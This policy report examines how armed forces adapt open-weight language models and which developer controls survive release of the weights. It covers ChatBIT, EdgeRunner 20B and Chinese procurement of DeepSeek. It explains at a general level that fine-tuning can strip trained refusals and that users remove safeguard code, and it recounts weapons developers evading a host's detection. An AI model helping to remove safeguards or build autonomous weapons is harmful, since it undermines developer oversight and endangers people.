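# Military use of open-weight AI models and what their developers can control

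## What a developer gives up by publishing model weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and many of Alibaba's Qwen models. Their developers built them for general uses such as answering questions, writing code and summarizing documents. Armed forces, defense contractors and weapons builders have since used such models for their own tasks, from drafting staff papers to coordinating groups of drones. Military repurposing means adapting a general-purpose model to a military task, either by retraining it or by building it into a larger system. A developer that has published its model's weights often isn't involved in this repurposing and may never learn of it.

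A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or another provider, and people use it through accounts. The host can close an account, but it cannot control software that runs elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a user, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, had Claude, the company's hosted model, write much of a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the design. But the platform ran on local models on the premises, so the ban did not affect the finished product. A developer would be just as unable to cut off an army that had its own copy of a model.

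### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small program that does arithmetic with them. The program turns text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next word. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through it and gradually adjusts the weights toward values that would have predicted the text better. For leading models, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training.

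Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a specialized dataset, such as medical notes or military manuals. It needs far less data and computing power than the original training, so a university laboratory or a mid-sized contractor can do it.

Developers use the same technique to train a model to refuse requests on grounds of safety or policy. They show it examples of unwanted requests and adjust its weights until it declines them. The refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a user who can change the weights can train it away. Bengio and colleagues also describe users removing the parts of the surrounding code that block harmful uses.

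### From hosted access to fully open release

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access that developers can give to their models. At the most closed level, outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. At the next three levels, people can use the model only through a particular application (the image generator Midjourney v7), call it from other software through a programming interface, or API (Claude 4), or also fine-tune it through that API (GPT-5). The weights stay with the host at all four levels, even when a customer has paid to adjust them.

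Open-weight release is the next step, and the one where control passes from the developer to whoever downloads the model. Llama 4 and R1 were released this way. A developer can go further and publish the training data and code, either with license restrictions on use, as the BigScience research project did with its model BLOOM, or with none.

People often call all of these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its source code and a license that places few conditions on using or changing it. Most published models come without their training data or training code, and Llama's license adds restrictions. The confusion is understandable in defense circles, where open-source software is already common. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that over 96 percent of civil and military codebases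 contain open-source software, and that the meaning of an "open" foundation model is much less settled. The missing data and code matter little for military repurposing, because the weights are enough to run and retrain a model. The lack of data and code mostly hurts people who want to find out what the model learned from.

### Which controls survive publication

A company that hosts its model can intervene at many points. Bengio and colleagues list user interactions, inputs and outputs, the model's internal computations and written reasoning, and the hardware. When something looks wrong, the host can log, filter or flag it, or shut the system down.

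OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) shows how a developer uses these powers with a military customer. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense.) OpenAI supplies its models for classified work only through the cloud. It runs its own safety software around them, updates the classifiers that check for forbidden uses, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and can end the contract if the department breaks it. A host can also refuse whole groups of customers. Anthropic, in a statement about the Department of War, said it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party.

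| Control | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The host chooses its users and can ban them | Anyone can download a copy; there is no account to close |
| Logs | The host can record and review use | Any records belong to whoever runs the copy |
| Input and output filters | The host screens requests and answers | The user decides whether to run any |
| Updates | The host can fix a flaw for everyone at once | The developer can offer a new version; users may keep the old one |
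| Withdrawal | The host can switch the model off | Websites can remove their copies; nobody can recall the rest |
| Acceptable use policy | The host can cut off a user who breaks it | The license still applies on paper, with no cut-off behind it |
| Trained refusals | Users have no direct access to the weights | They last until someone trains them away |
| Subjects left out of training | The model lacks the knowledge | It still lacks the knowledge until someone teaches it |

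The first five controls require a host, so publishing the weights removes them almost entirely. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face can still take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual misusers but not for a determined one who can find a copy elsewhere. The last three rows cover the controls a developer can still release with the weights: the license, the model's refusals, and the deliberate omission of material from its training.

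A company that hosts its model has a chance to notice people using it to develop weapons, but it may not notice them in time. Several of the weapons developers whom Anthropic banned had disguised their location or split their work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the project.

A developer can lose the host's powers even if it keeps the weights unpublished. Anthropic never published Claude's weights, yet in April 2026 it told a US appeals court that it has no visibility into Claude and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Newsday's account of the same filing specifies that this concerns classified military networks. Anthropic had a reason to stress the point, since it was fighting the government's claim that it might interfere with military systems. But Anthropic's statement fits how such networks work, because a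 customer that runs the model on its own network controls the logs and filters.

A developer's technical powers therefore depend on who runs the copy, and publishing the weights lets many more people run one. Anthropic still knew its customer, had a contract with it, and could decline to supply the next version. The developer of an open-weight model has made it available to everyone, including people it would never have signed a contract with.

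### The kill chain and three military functions

Armed forces call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means identifying a person, vehicle or facility of interest and working out why it matters. Fixing means establishing where it is at a given time, and tracking means keeping that position current. In the target step, staff decide what to strike, with which weapon and in what order. Engaging is the strike itself, and assessing means checking its effects. Each step has traditionally required expert labor. Anthropic argues that much of the protection people and facilities have from being found comes from the cost of that labor rather than from secrecy, since the data are often free or cheap to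 buy.

Three kinds of military work recur in the documented cases, and they touch the chain at different points.

In command and staff work, an officer might give a model forty pages of supply reports and ask for a one-page summary and a draft order for the next day's convoys. Most military work is closer to this than to combat. Fortune (2026) describes the bulk of it as unclassified and routine, with many documents on personnel, logistics and contracting. ChatBIT, which Chinese researchers built on a Llama model, falls into this category. At its upper end, staff work overlaps with operational planning, which Anthropic lists among Claude's uses in US national security agencies.

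Targeting support means finding, locating, identifying or ranking targets without ordering a strike. For example, an analyst might give a model a photograph that a soldier posted online and ask where the soldier took it. The answer helps pinpoint a position, but a person still has to decide what to do with it.

Swarm coordination software lets several drones share information and divide tasks with little human direction. If six drones are searching a valley and one crashes, the other five can divide its area among themselves without asking an operator. This autonomy can cover every step from finding a target to attacking it. In a design by a Russia-based team banned by Anthropic, a small onboard language model would control when a drone attacks, observes or returns to base, and could select a target and order detonation with no human involved. The team had got as far as simulation and tests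 on real circuit boards.

### Why armed forces want their own copies

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for a military to use an open-weight model. A self-hosted model runs on the user's own hardware and sends nothing to an outside company. This advantage is smaller for the Pentagon, because vendors will install their models on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and five others that agreed to put their AI on networks for secret and more highly classified data. A small country's army, or one that American companies refuse to serve, has no such offer.

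A hosted model is useless to a unit that has lost its link to the data center, and jamming is routine in current wars. Edge deployment, which means running the model on a laptop, a vehicle or the drone itself, removes the need for a link. Under its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI refuses to supply models for edge devices because someone could use them there in autonomous lethal weapons. That refusal covers the models in the agreement. In August 2025 OpenAI also published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which use the same technology, are somewhat weaker and are available to anyone. The smaller one runs on a good laptop.

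A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up control over how the model is changed. Militaries routinely ask about targets, explosives and casualties, and a model trained for civilian use may refuse to answer. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI had said in February that it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards for national security work. A military that uses a hosted model has to negotiate such changes with the developer, but one that has a copy of the weights can retrain the model without the developer's agreement.

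Retraining also teaches a general model military vocabulary and procedure. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) calls the effort of turning a civilian capability into a military one "convertibility costs" and argues that general-purpose models lower them sharply, since a language model for customer support can become a tool for intelligence analysis. Some of that effort remains whatever the developer publishes, including, according to Hickey, the work of joining a model to military hardware, testing it in military conditions and making it fit existing defense systems.

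The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also raised concerns about depending on a single model. Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). When the talks failed, the department had to move its classified systems to other vendors, and by September 2026 it estimated that the work was about 90 percent done. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, called reliance on a single model a mistake. Most of the replacement vendors offer hosted models, but Michael also described using open-source suppliers as a new effort at the department. One of the eight companies cleared in May was Reflection, a startup that released its first open model, Beam, in October (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI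 unveils its first open model, Beam*).

A user who self-hosts a model needs hardware and people who can maintain the system, and the model will be somewhat behind the best ones. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the gap was less than a year, which hardly matters for summarizing supply reports.

### Three kinds of user

The same control can stop one user and mean nothing to another, so it helps to keep three apart.

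A military that the developer approves of is the easiest user to hold to terms, because it signs contracts, courts can hear its disputes, and it has reasons to care about its suppliers' goodwill. Outsiders can also sometimes check on it. The Intercept, for example, uncovered the request for minimal refusals through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The main question for such a user is what the terms should allow. Trained refusals are mostly a nuisance to both sides, and the developer may help to reduce them.

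A rival state is beyond the reach of courts in the developer's country, so it can ignore the license, and it has the engineers and money to retrain the model to remove refusals. If a hosting service bans it, it can run a downloaded copy instead. One China-based user, whom Anthropic linked to research institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences, was already running a self-hosted model alongside Claude while building software to rank air-defense targets. Against such a user, the developer can only limit the model's capabilities before release. Which states count as rivals depends on the developer. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and for a Chinese company the Chinese army may be the approved customer and the Pentagon the rival.

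A small armed group also ignores licenses, but it has few specialists and little equipment, so refusals, and the difficulty of removing them, could matter most for this kind of user. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but they worry about highly motivated users. A cell in northern Yemen used several instances of Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic could see that question and ban the accounts, but no company would have known of the test if the cell had asked a model running on its own computer.

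Some users fall between armed groups and states. Anthropic judged the Russian drone team to be freelancers rather than a state body, though the team said it had funding from the Ministry of Defence, which Anthropic could not verify. Such a team has more skill than most armed groups but less money than a state. How much a safeguard limits it depends on how much work the safeguard takes to remove.

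## Fine-tuning public models for command and staff work

Two teams have published papers on turning an American open-weight model into a military assistant. Chinese researchers built ChatBIT on Meta's Llama, and EdgeRunner AI, a startup near Seattle, built EdgeRunner 20B on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Both systems answer written questions and do not aim weapons. The claims in both papers go well beyond what their tests support.

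### ChatBIT

张, 李 and colleagues (2024) present ChatBIT in *大语言模型驱动的开源情报认知* ("Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition"). Open-source intelligence is information gathered from public material such as news and social media, and is unrelated to open-source software. Three of the six authors work at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University, and two at institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese army's leading research body. The National University of Defense Technology publishes the journal, but the paper's only listed grant is from Beijing's municipal science foundation. So military researchers helped to build ChatBIT for military purposes, but there is no sign that the army ordered it.

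The researchers set out to address hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, which they thought made existing models unfit for intelligence work. They collected about 100,000 military dialogue records from the internet and used them to fine-tune a Llama model with 13 billion parameters.

ChatBIT was almost certainly built on the first Llama, which was more than a year old when the ChatBIT paper appeared, although some accounts say it was Llama 2. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, the Reuters story by Pomfret and Pang that made ChatBIT widely known, called the base model Llama 2, and RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) repeated this. But the Reuters story also said that Meta released the model in February 2023, which is when the first Llama came out. Llama 2 followed that July. Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for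 Military and Security AI Applications* (2024) also says "Llama 2", but cites the paper on the first Llama and its training set of one trillion tokens (word fragments). The ChatBIT abstract says "LLaMA-13B", the original model's name and spelling. The ChatBIT paper also compares ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that a team from several universities had fine-tuned from the first Llama. The later Vicuna based on Llama 2 was called v1.5.

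The claim that ChatBIT reaches about 90 percent of GPT-4's performance is also confused. The figure comes from a test of Vicuna, a different chatbot, by its maker, LMSYS. In *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS put 80 questions to five chatbots and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Vicuna's total score was 92 percent of that of ChatGPT, which then ran on the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 itself was not tested. LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific". Cheung reported the result as roughly 90 percent of GPT-4's performance, and Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had beaten some models that were about 90 percent as capable as "ChatGPT-4". Readers could easily have mistaken that for a measurement of ChatBIT.

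张 and colleagues reported modest gains. ChatBIT beat Vicuna by between 1.6 and 3.2 points on BLEU, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Researchers mostly use these measures to grade translations and summaries. They are a poor test of truth because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the reference. If the reference gives a missile's range as 3,000 kilometers, an answer of 300 kilometers in the same words scores almost as well as the right one. The gains therefore can't show that ChatBIT hallucinates less, which was the point of the project.

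Vicuna was also easy to beat. Its makers had trained it on conversations that ordinary ChatGPT users chose to share, and Chinese researchers complain that Llama was trained on too little Chinese text. Any model fine-tuned on military dialogues would probably come closer to the wording of military reference answers, even if it had learned few new facts. Cheung describes two sample answers in which ChatBIT did better, one on the US Army Research Laboratory and one on a metric for evaluating weapons systems, but the developers picked these examples themselves.

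Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that ChatBIT's 100,000 training records were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens in most training sets. She was right to doubt what ChatBIT had gained, but she was comparing fine-tuning data with pretraining data. Llama had already learned language from its trillion tokens, and Vicuna's developers fine-tuned Llama on only 70,000 conversations.

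The researchers who built ChatBIT meant it for intelligence analysis first, and planned to explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions later. Pomfret and Pang noted that the researchers did not specify whether the model had been put into service. China's defense ministry did not reply to Reuters, and Meta called any use by the Chinese army unauthorized. Cheung concludes that adaptations of Llama are improving China's defense capabilities, but the published evidence on ChatBIT shows only that a laboratory model outperformed an old chatbot.

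Two Chinese arms manufacturers studied military uses of Llama 2, though only in simulation. According to Cheung, researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used it to choose the overall approach to jamming enemy radar, while a second learning program made the moment-to-moment adjustments. Together, the two raised the simulation's reward score by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at NORINCO, which makes weapons for the Chinese army, explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in exercises.

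### EdgeRunner 20B

EdgeRunner AI started from a much better model and used 16 times as many records. *EDGERUNNER 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, for soldiers' laptops that have no network connection. OpenAI's refusal to supply edge devices under its Pentagon agreement did not prevent this, because EdgeRunner used the published weights.

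The training data consist of 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. Language models did most of the work of preparing them:

1. Software extracts the text of each document and cuts it into chunks.
2. A language model summarizes the whole document, so that the chunks don't lose their context.
3. A second model reads each chunk with the summary and writes several questions and answers about it.
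4. A third model checks every pair. It passes the good ones, repairs those with small faults such as bad formatting, and throws out the rest.

For example, this process might use a manual on field sanitation to produce a question about how a medic should prevent disease in a camp, and an answer based on the manual. Paying people to write 1.6 million such pairs would have cost too much.

The company also made four test sets. A former Army cyber expert wrote the 142 cyber questions from scratch. Language models helped produce the questions and answers for the other three sets, and three Army officers checked them. FitzGerald and colleagues then compared their model with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading hosted model at the time, at three levels of reasoning effort. At higher levels, the model works through a question for longer before answering.

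| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mostly infantry) | 180 | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner wins |
| Combat medic | 446 | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 wins |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 wins | EdgeRunner wins | EdgeRunner wins |

EdgeRunner's model won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven. Fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities, so the company ran six public tests of skills such as science, mathematics and instruction-following, again at three levels of effort. The fine-tuned model was significantly worse than the original in only one of the 18 comparisons, on grade-school mathematics at low effort.

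The model is small enough to run on ordinary computers, though it can be slow. FitzGerald and colleagues measured 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air and put the average answer at 2,625 tokens including reasoning, so an average answer takes nearly two minutes. It takes about half a minute on a MacBook Pro, and GPT-5 takes about 17 seconds over the internet.

### Whether the tests show parity

The paper's title claims "military task parity with GPT-5", and its abstract says that the model matches or exceeds GPT-5 "with 95%+ statistical significance" in all but two comparisons. Both claims wrongly treat ties as evidence that the models are equal. FitzGerald and colleagues called a tie whenever the difference was too small, or the data too noisy, to rule out chance. They did not test for equality, which would have meant choosing a margin beforehand, say 10 percent more errors, and showing that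 the true difference lies within it.

In the cyber results, EdgeRunner's model made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 at medium effort, with a standard error of 56 percentage points. This counts as a tie, but the estimate is so imprecise that the model could plausibly make half as many errors as GPT-5 or twice as many. On the medic questions at the same setting, it made 32 percent more errors, which also counts as a tie.

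FitzGerald and colleagues withhold the actual scores and publish only errors relative to GPT-5's. That makes the figures hard to interpret, because 39 percent more errors is trivial if GPT-5 gets one question in a hundred wrong and serious if it gets one in three wrong. The actual error rate can be roughly inferred from the standard errors, which are so large for the cyber set that GPT-5 probably got fewer than one question in ten wrong. The whole gap may therefore be about five questions.

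Results on the set of 5,000 questions are much more precise, with standard errors below 2 percentage points. EdgeRunner's model made about 5 percent fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium and high effort, and about 5 percent more at low effort. This is the best evidence for the company's claim, since the two models performed similarly.

However, this test favors EdgeRunner's model. EdgeRunner produced the questions with a version of the pipeline that had produced its training data. The company removed questions that closely matched a training record, but the model could still have trained on other questions about the same manuals. GPT-5 had no such preparation. The test also gave the models no documents to consult. A staff officer would normally give the model the relevant manual or report, and EdgeRunner's own product has a search function for this purpose. The test therefore measures how well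 each model remembers military doctrine, which is what fine-tuning on doctrine should improve most.

A third language model graded each answer against the reference answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. This works well for questions with one right answer, but many military questions have more than one. One published sample question is how "systemic disruption" helps to defeat an enemy in a city, and the reference answer is a list that includes cutting off supplies and winning over residents. An experienced officer could give a good answer that had little in common with that list. A model trained on text from the same pipeline is more likely to give an answer that resembles it.

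Outside researchers can't check these results because EdgeRunner keeps the tests private for national security reasons, though US service members and civil servants can ask for an audit. All 20 authors work for the company, including its chief executive, and Carahsoft, a firm that sells software to the public sector, offers the paper as product literature. EdgeRunner therefore has a commercial incentive to describe seven ties as parity, although that doesn't make the results wrong.

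FitzGerald and colleagues never report how gpt-oss-20b scored on the military tests before they fine-tuned it. If the original model was already close to GPT-5, OpenAI deserves most of the credit, and fine-tuning on 1.6 million records added little.

Remembering doctrine is only part of staff work. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests how well models make military decisions, including whether they respect legal constraints. Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model, scored 92 percent for legal compliance, and three large open-weight models scored between 76 and 82 percent. Three small models meant for edge devices scored between 31 and 39 percent. EdgeRunner's model was not tested. It is several times larger than the three small models and was trained for military use, so it might do much better, but a commander couldn't tell that from a high score on questions about manuals.

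The company has shown that a model on a laptop can answer questions about US military manuals roughly as well as GPT-5 could from memory in 2025. That may be enough for a medic or supply officer without a network connection.

### What American forces use

For unclassified office work, the Pentagon already has hosted models. Fortune describes ChatGPT Mil, a version of ChatGPT on the department's GenAI.mil platform that keeps data within its own environment and doesn't use it to train OpenAI's models. Cost is a weak reason to avoid such services for ordinary questions and answers, which FitzGerald and colleagues estimate would cost about $249 per user per year through GPT-5. Their case for local models is stronger for agents that carry out long tasks on their own, which would cost about $6,300 a year, and for constant background monitoring, which would cost more than $14,000. However, their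 comparison leaves out the price of the laptops needed to run local models.

The Army also has its own assistant, CamoGPT, which its Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C) began prototyping in 2024. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that thousands of people use it every day. The tool draws on internal doctrine and training materials and can handle some classified information. A newer Army system gives staff a choice of more than 23 approved commercial models.

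EdgeRunner has research agreements with the Army and Air Force research laboratories (EdgeRunner AI, *EdgeRunner Selected for Dual CRADAs*). In April 2026 it won a Space Force contract to install its platform within six months for staff who buy equipment (EdgeRunner AI, *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents*, 2026). The same month, Defense One (2026) described WarClaw, the company's agent for searching databases, interpreting intelligence reports and drafting briefings. In June, the Polish technology site Spider's Web reported that the company's AI had gained access to classified US military data (*Wpuścili AI do tajnych danych armii. Ma działać nawet pod ostrzałem*, 2026).

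EdgeRunner's closest collaboration is with AI2C. In August 2026 the two announced EdgeRunner-Camo, a model for Army users that runs without a network connection. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reports that it reduced errors by up to 37 percent on six new Army tests. That figure is the best of the six results, and the announcement does not name the model used for comparison. The partners said the model "will be deployed", so it was not yet in service at the time. They did not name the base model, so it is unclear whether Camo is derived from gpt-oss.

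These agreements show that the armed forces are interested and, in the Space Force's case, willing to pay, but not that EdgeRunner 20B itself is in routine use anywhere. Apart from a drone contest that involved OpenAI's open models, EdgeRunner's work is the clearest American military use of gpt-oss.

In November 2024, days after the Reuters story on ChatBIT, the American company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. Scale AI offers it to government users through its Donovan platform. Defense Llama has been available to American forces for two years, but that is weak evidence of how much they rely on it. Scale AI's early advertising showed the model answering a question about choosing bombs for an airstrike, and The Intercept reported that weapons experts considered the answer worthless.

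### What adaptation takes

Most of the data are free, because the US military publishes a large part of its doctrine. Anyone can download it and train on it, including a Chinese or Russian team. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) in South Korea built a defense model from open-access American doctrine, government documents and ten years of defense news. Some of them work for Hanwha Systems, a Korean defense contractor.

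Records of what soldiers ask are much harder to get. For EdgeRunner-Camo, the partners drew on 1.4 million CamoGPT conversations containing 17.7 million messages, according to 商傳媒's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. They removed personal information, questions unrelated to military work, and questions that a model could answer only with outside tools. An army can collect such records only after it has given many people a working assistant, so forces that started early have an advantage.

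The computing for fine-tuning can cost little. LMSYS trained Vicuna in one day on eight data-center chips for about $300 at discounted cloud rates, or around $1,000 without the discount. ChatBIT used a base model of the same size and a slightly larger dataset, so its training probably cost about as much. Cheung adds that Chinese researchers use LoRA, an even cheaper technique that trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged.

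EdgeRunner's project was far bigger. The company did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs on a cluster of machines, and trained the final version on ten passes through its 1.6 million records. Much of this effort went into small improvements. A similar run with only one pass through the data scored within the margin of error of the final version on all four military tests.

Skill matters more than that result suggests, because bad training settings can make a model much worse. When FitzGerald and colleagues made each training step ten times larger and changed nothing else, errors on the general military test doubled, and errors on the combat arms test more than quadrupled. Adding worked reasoning to the training data also made their model worse. A team needs to experiment and have good tests to find these problems, but it doesn't need to be large. The U.S. Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE* describes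 the group behind CamoGPT as three service members, four contracted software developers and a contracted team leader.

A small team can therefore do this work if it starts from a good base model. The difference in base models probably explains most of the difference in quality between ChatBIT and EdgeRunner 20B. An army that keeps its data and tests can repeat the fine-tuning each time a developer publishes a better model.

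## Chinese military use of DeepSeek, Qwen and self-hosted models

The researchers who built ChatBIT had to start from an American model, but since early 2025 China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has had strong Chinese models to choose from. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, both with open weights. By February, military buyers were asking suppliers for products that used these models.

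Almost everything outsiders know about Chinese military use of these models comes from patents, purchasing notices, research papers and advertisements. These records mostly show what Chinese officers want and what companies hope to sell them. None of the studies discussed here documents a weapon or targeting system in service that runs on DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. The PLA keeps such details secret, so one may exist.

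### What each kind of record proves

In a hypothetical case, a university patents a method that lets one officer direct fifty drones. A brigade then issues a tender (a public request for bids) for such a system, and a software company wins the contract. The company demonstrates the system to generals on a test range, and two years later the brigade uses it on exercises. The project can end at any of these steps, and each step leaves a different kind of record.

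| Record | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Patent or research paper | Someone worked out a method | Whether anyone built it |
| Tender | A military unit wanted a product | Whether anyone supplied it |
| Contract award | A supplier promised to deliver it | Whether it works and troops use it |
| Demonstration | A machine or program exists | What the AI contributed, and how much the maker staged |
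| A host's records of its users | What someone built with the model | Who they worked for, and what happened to the product |
| Fielded system | Units have it | How well it performs in combat |

Patents are especially easy to overrate. In October 2024, a research academy belonging to the arms maker NORINCO applied to patent a military language model for intelligence work. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes the design. The academy would take a model based on ChatGLM, an open-weight family from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and fine-tune it on material from spies, intercepted signals and public sources. The patent office granted the application in May 2025. The grant means an examiner accepted the method as new, but it didn't require anyone to have built the model.

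### The Reuters investigation

In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Its reporters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that involved DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. They could not establish whether all the products described in the records had been built.

In February 2025, NORINCO unveiled the P60, a military vehicle "powered by DeepSeek". It can reportedly do combat-support work autonomously at 50 kilometers an hour, and Communist Party officials promoted it as an early result of China's AI effort. The unveiling is good evidence that the P60 exists, but it reveals little about what DeepSeek adds. Reuters did not report what DeepSeek does in the vehicle, and NORINCO did not answer its questions. DeepSeek probably doesn't steer, because a self-driving vehicle has to react to its cameras many times a second,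 while DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models work only with text and can take many seconds to answer. Interpreting orders or planning a route would suit them better. If NORINCO used either model, its engineers had at most about two months to add it, so they can't have designed the vehicle around it.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered planning system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios, each with its own terrain and arrangement of forces, in 48 seconds. They said a conventional team of planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The 48-hour figure can't come from a real trial, because it allows only about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too little time for any staff to assess terrain, forces and options.

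The system's reported rate works out to more than 200 scenarios a second. DeepSeek would need a cluster of powerful chips to write even a short paragraph about each one at that speed. Ordinary simulation software probably ran the scenarios, while DeepSeek set them up or summarized the results. The speed is also no evidence that the assessments were good. In March 2026, *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, an article for The Diplomat by the policy analyst Charles Sun, repeated the figures without the warning that Reuters had been unable to check them.

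The third example is a 2025 patent filing from Beihang University, which is known for military aviation research. The filing describes using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions when targeting "low, slow, small" threats, a military term for drones and light aircraft. The design is therefore for defending against other drones, and the model might, for instance, help decide which defender should intercept which intruder. Reuters did not mention any tests of the design.

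Two dozen of the tenders and patents Reuters saw concern drones that recognize and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. Small image-recognition programs already do much of that work without a language model. Reuters also described a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but could not find out whether anyone had supplied them.

### How many tenders, and how much money

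Other researchers have worked through larger sets of purchasing records. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* in the same week as the Reuters story. Haver had counted mentions of DeepSeek a few months earlier. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has produced three studies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers who wins contracts, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers what the PLA asks for. The article *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) identifies tenders that name particular models and chips.

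| Study | Records | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Tenders its reporters saw | 2025 | 12 involving DeepSeek, 1 mentioning Qwen |
| Jamestown Foundation | PLA procurement notices | Six months of 2025 | "Dozens" calling for DeepSeek-based tools |
| Haver | PLA and defense industry procurement records | February to May 2025 | Over 150 mentions of DeepSeek, some in the same document |
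| McFaul and colleagues | Contract awards | 2023–2024 | 2,857 related to AI |
| Probasco and colleagues | Tenders | 2023–2024 | Over 9,000 related to AI |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Procurement documents | Three years to early 2026 | Thousands related to AI; no total for DeepSeek |

The figures for DeepSeek differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Haver counted mentions, so one notice could be counted several times. Reuters counted only what its own reporters had seen, and could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders. But the studies all show that demand rose quickly in 2025, and both Reuters and Haver found that buyers named DeepSeek far more often than its Chinese rivals.

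Retellings also overstate the numbers. Sun wrote that Jamestown had looked at "hundreds of DeepSeek-specific procurement tenders". According to Reuters, Sunny Cheung, the Jamestown fellow who did the analysis, had gone through several hundred tenders in total. Jamestown puts the number that call for DeepSeek in the dozens. It also says that the PLA's purchasing platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or more than four million in six months. The DeepSeek tenders are a tiny share of these, as one would expect, since most of what an army buys has nothing to do with AI.

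Of the 2,857 awards in CSET's data, 2,090 include a price. These total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, while China's annual military budget is several hundred billion dollars. Probasco and colleagues found that most tenders had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and that none was for a major weapons system. They take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about a fifth.

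Public notices are a biased sample of what the PLA buys because they exclude classified contracts, and a serious targeting program would probably be classified. CSET's two large datasets also stop in December 2024, before R1 came out, so they can be used to identify the PLA's AI suppliers but not to study its use of DeepSeek since then. Outsiders can't easily check the tenders, which are no longer online. Probasco and colleagues omit references to individual tenders because they are sensitive, though readers can ask for details.

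News reports sometimes describe procurement requests as if they were trials. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarizes the CSET analysts' Foreign Affairs article, reports that the PLA "is testing" AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, ship tracking and target acquisition. But the analysts had studied procurement requests. Some of those requests will have led to tests, but we can't tell which from the requests alone.

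### What units ask for

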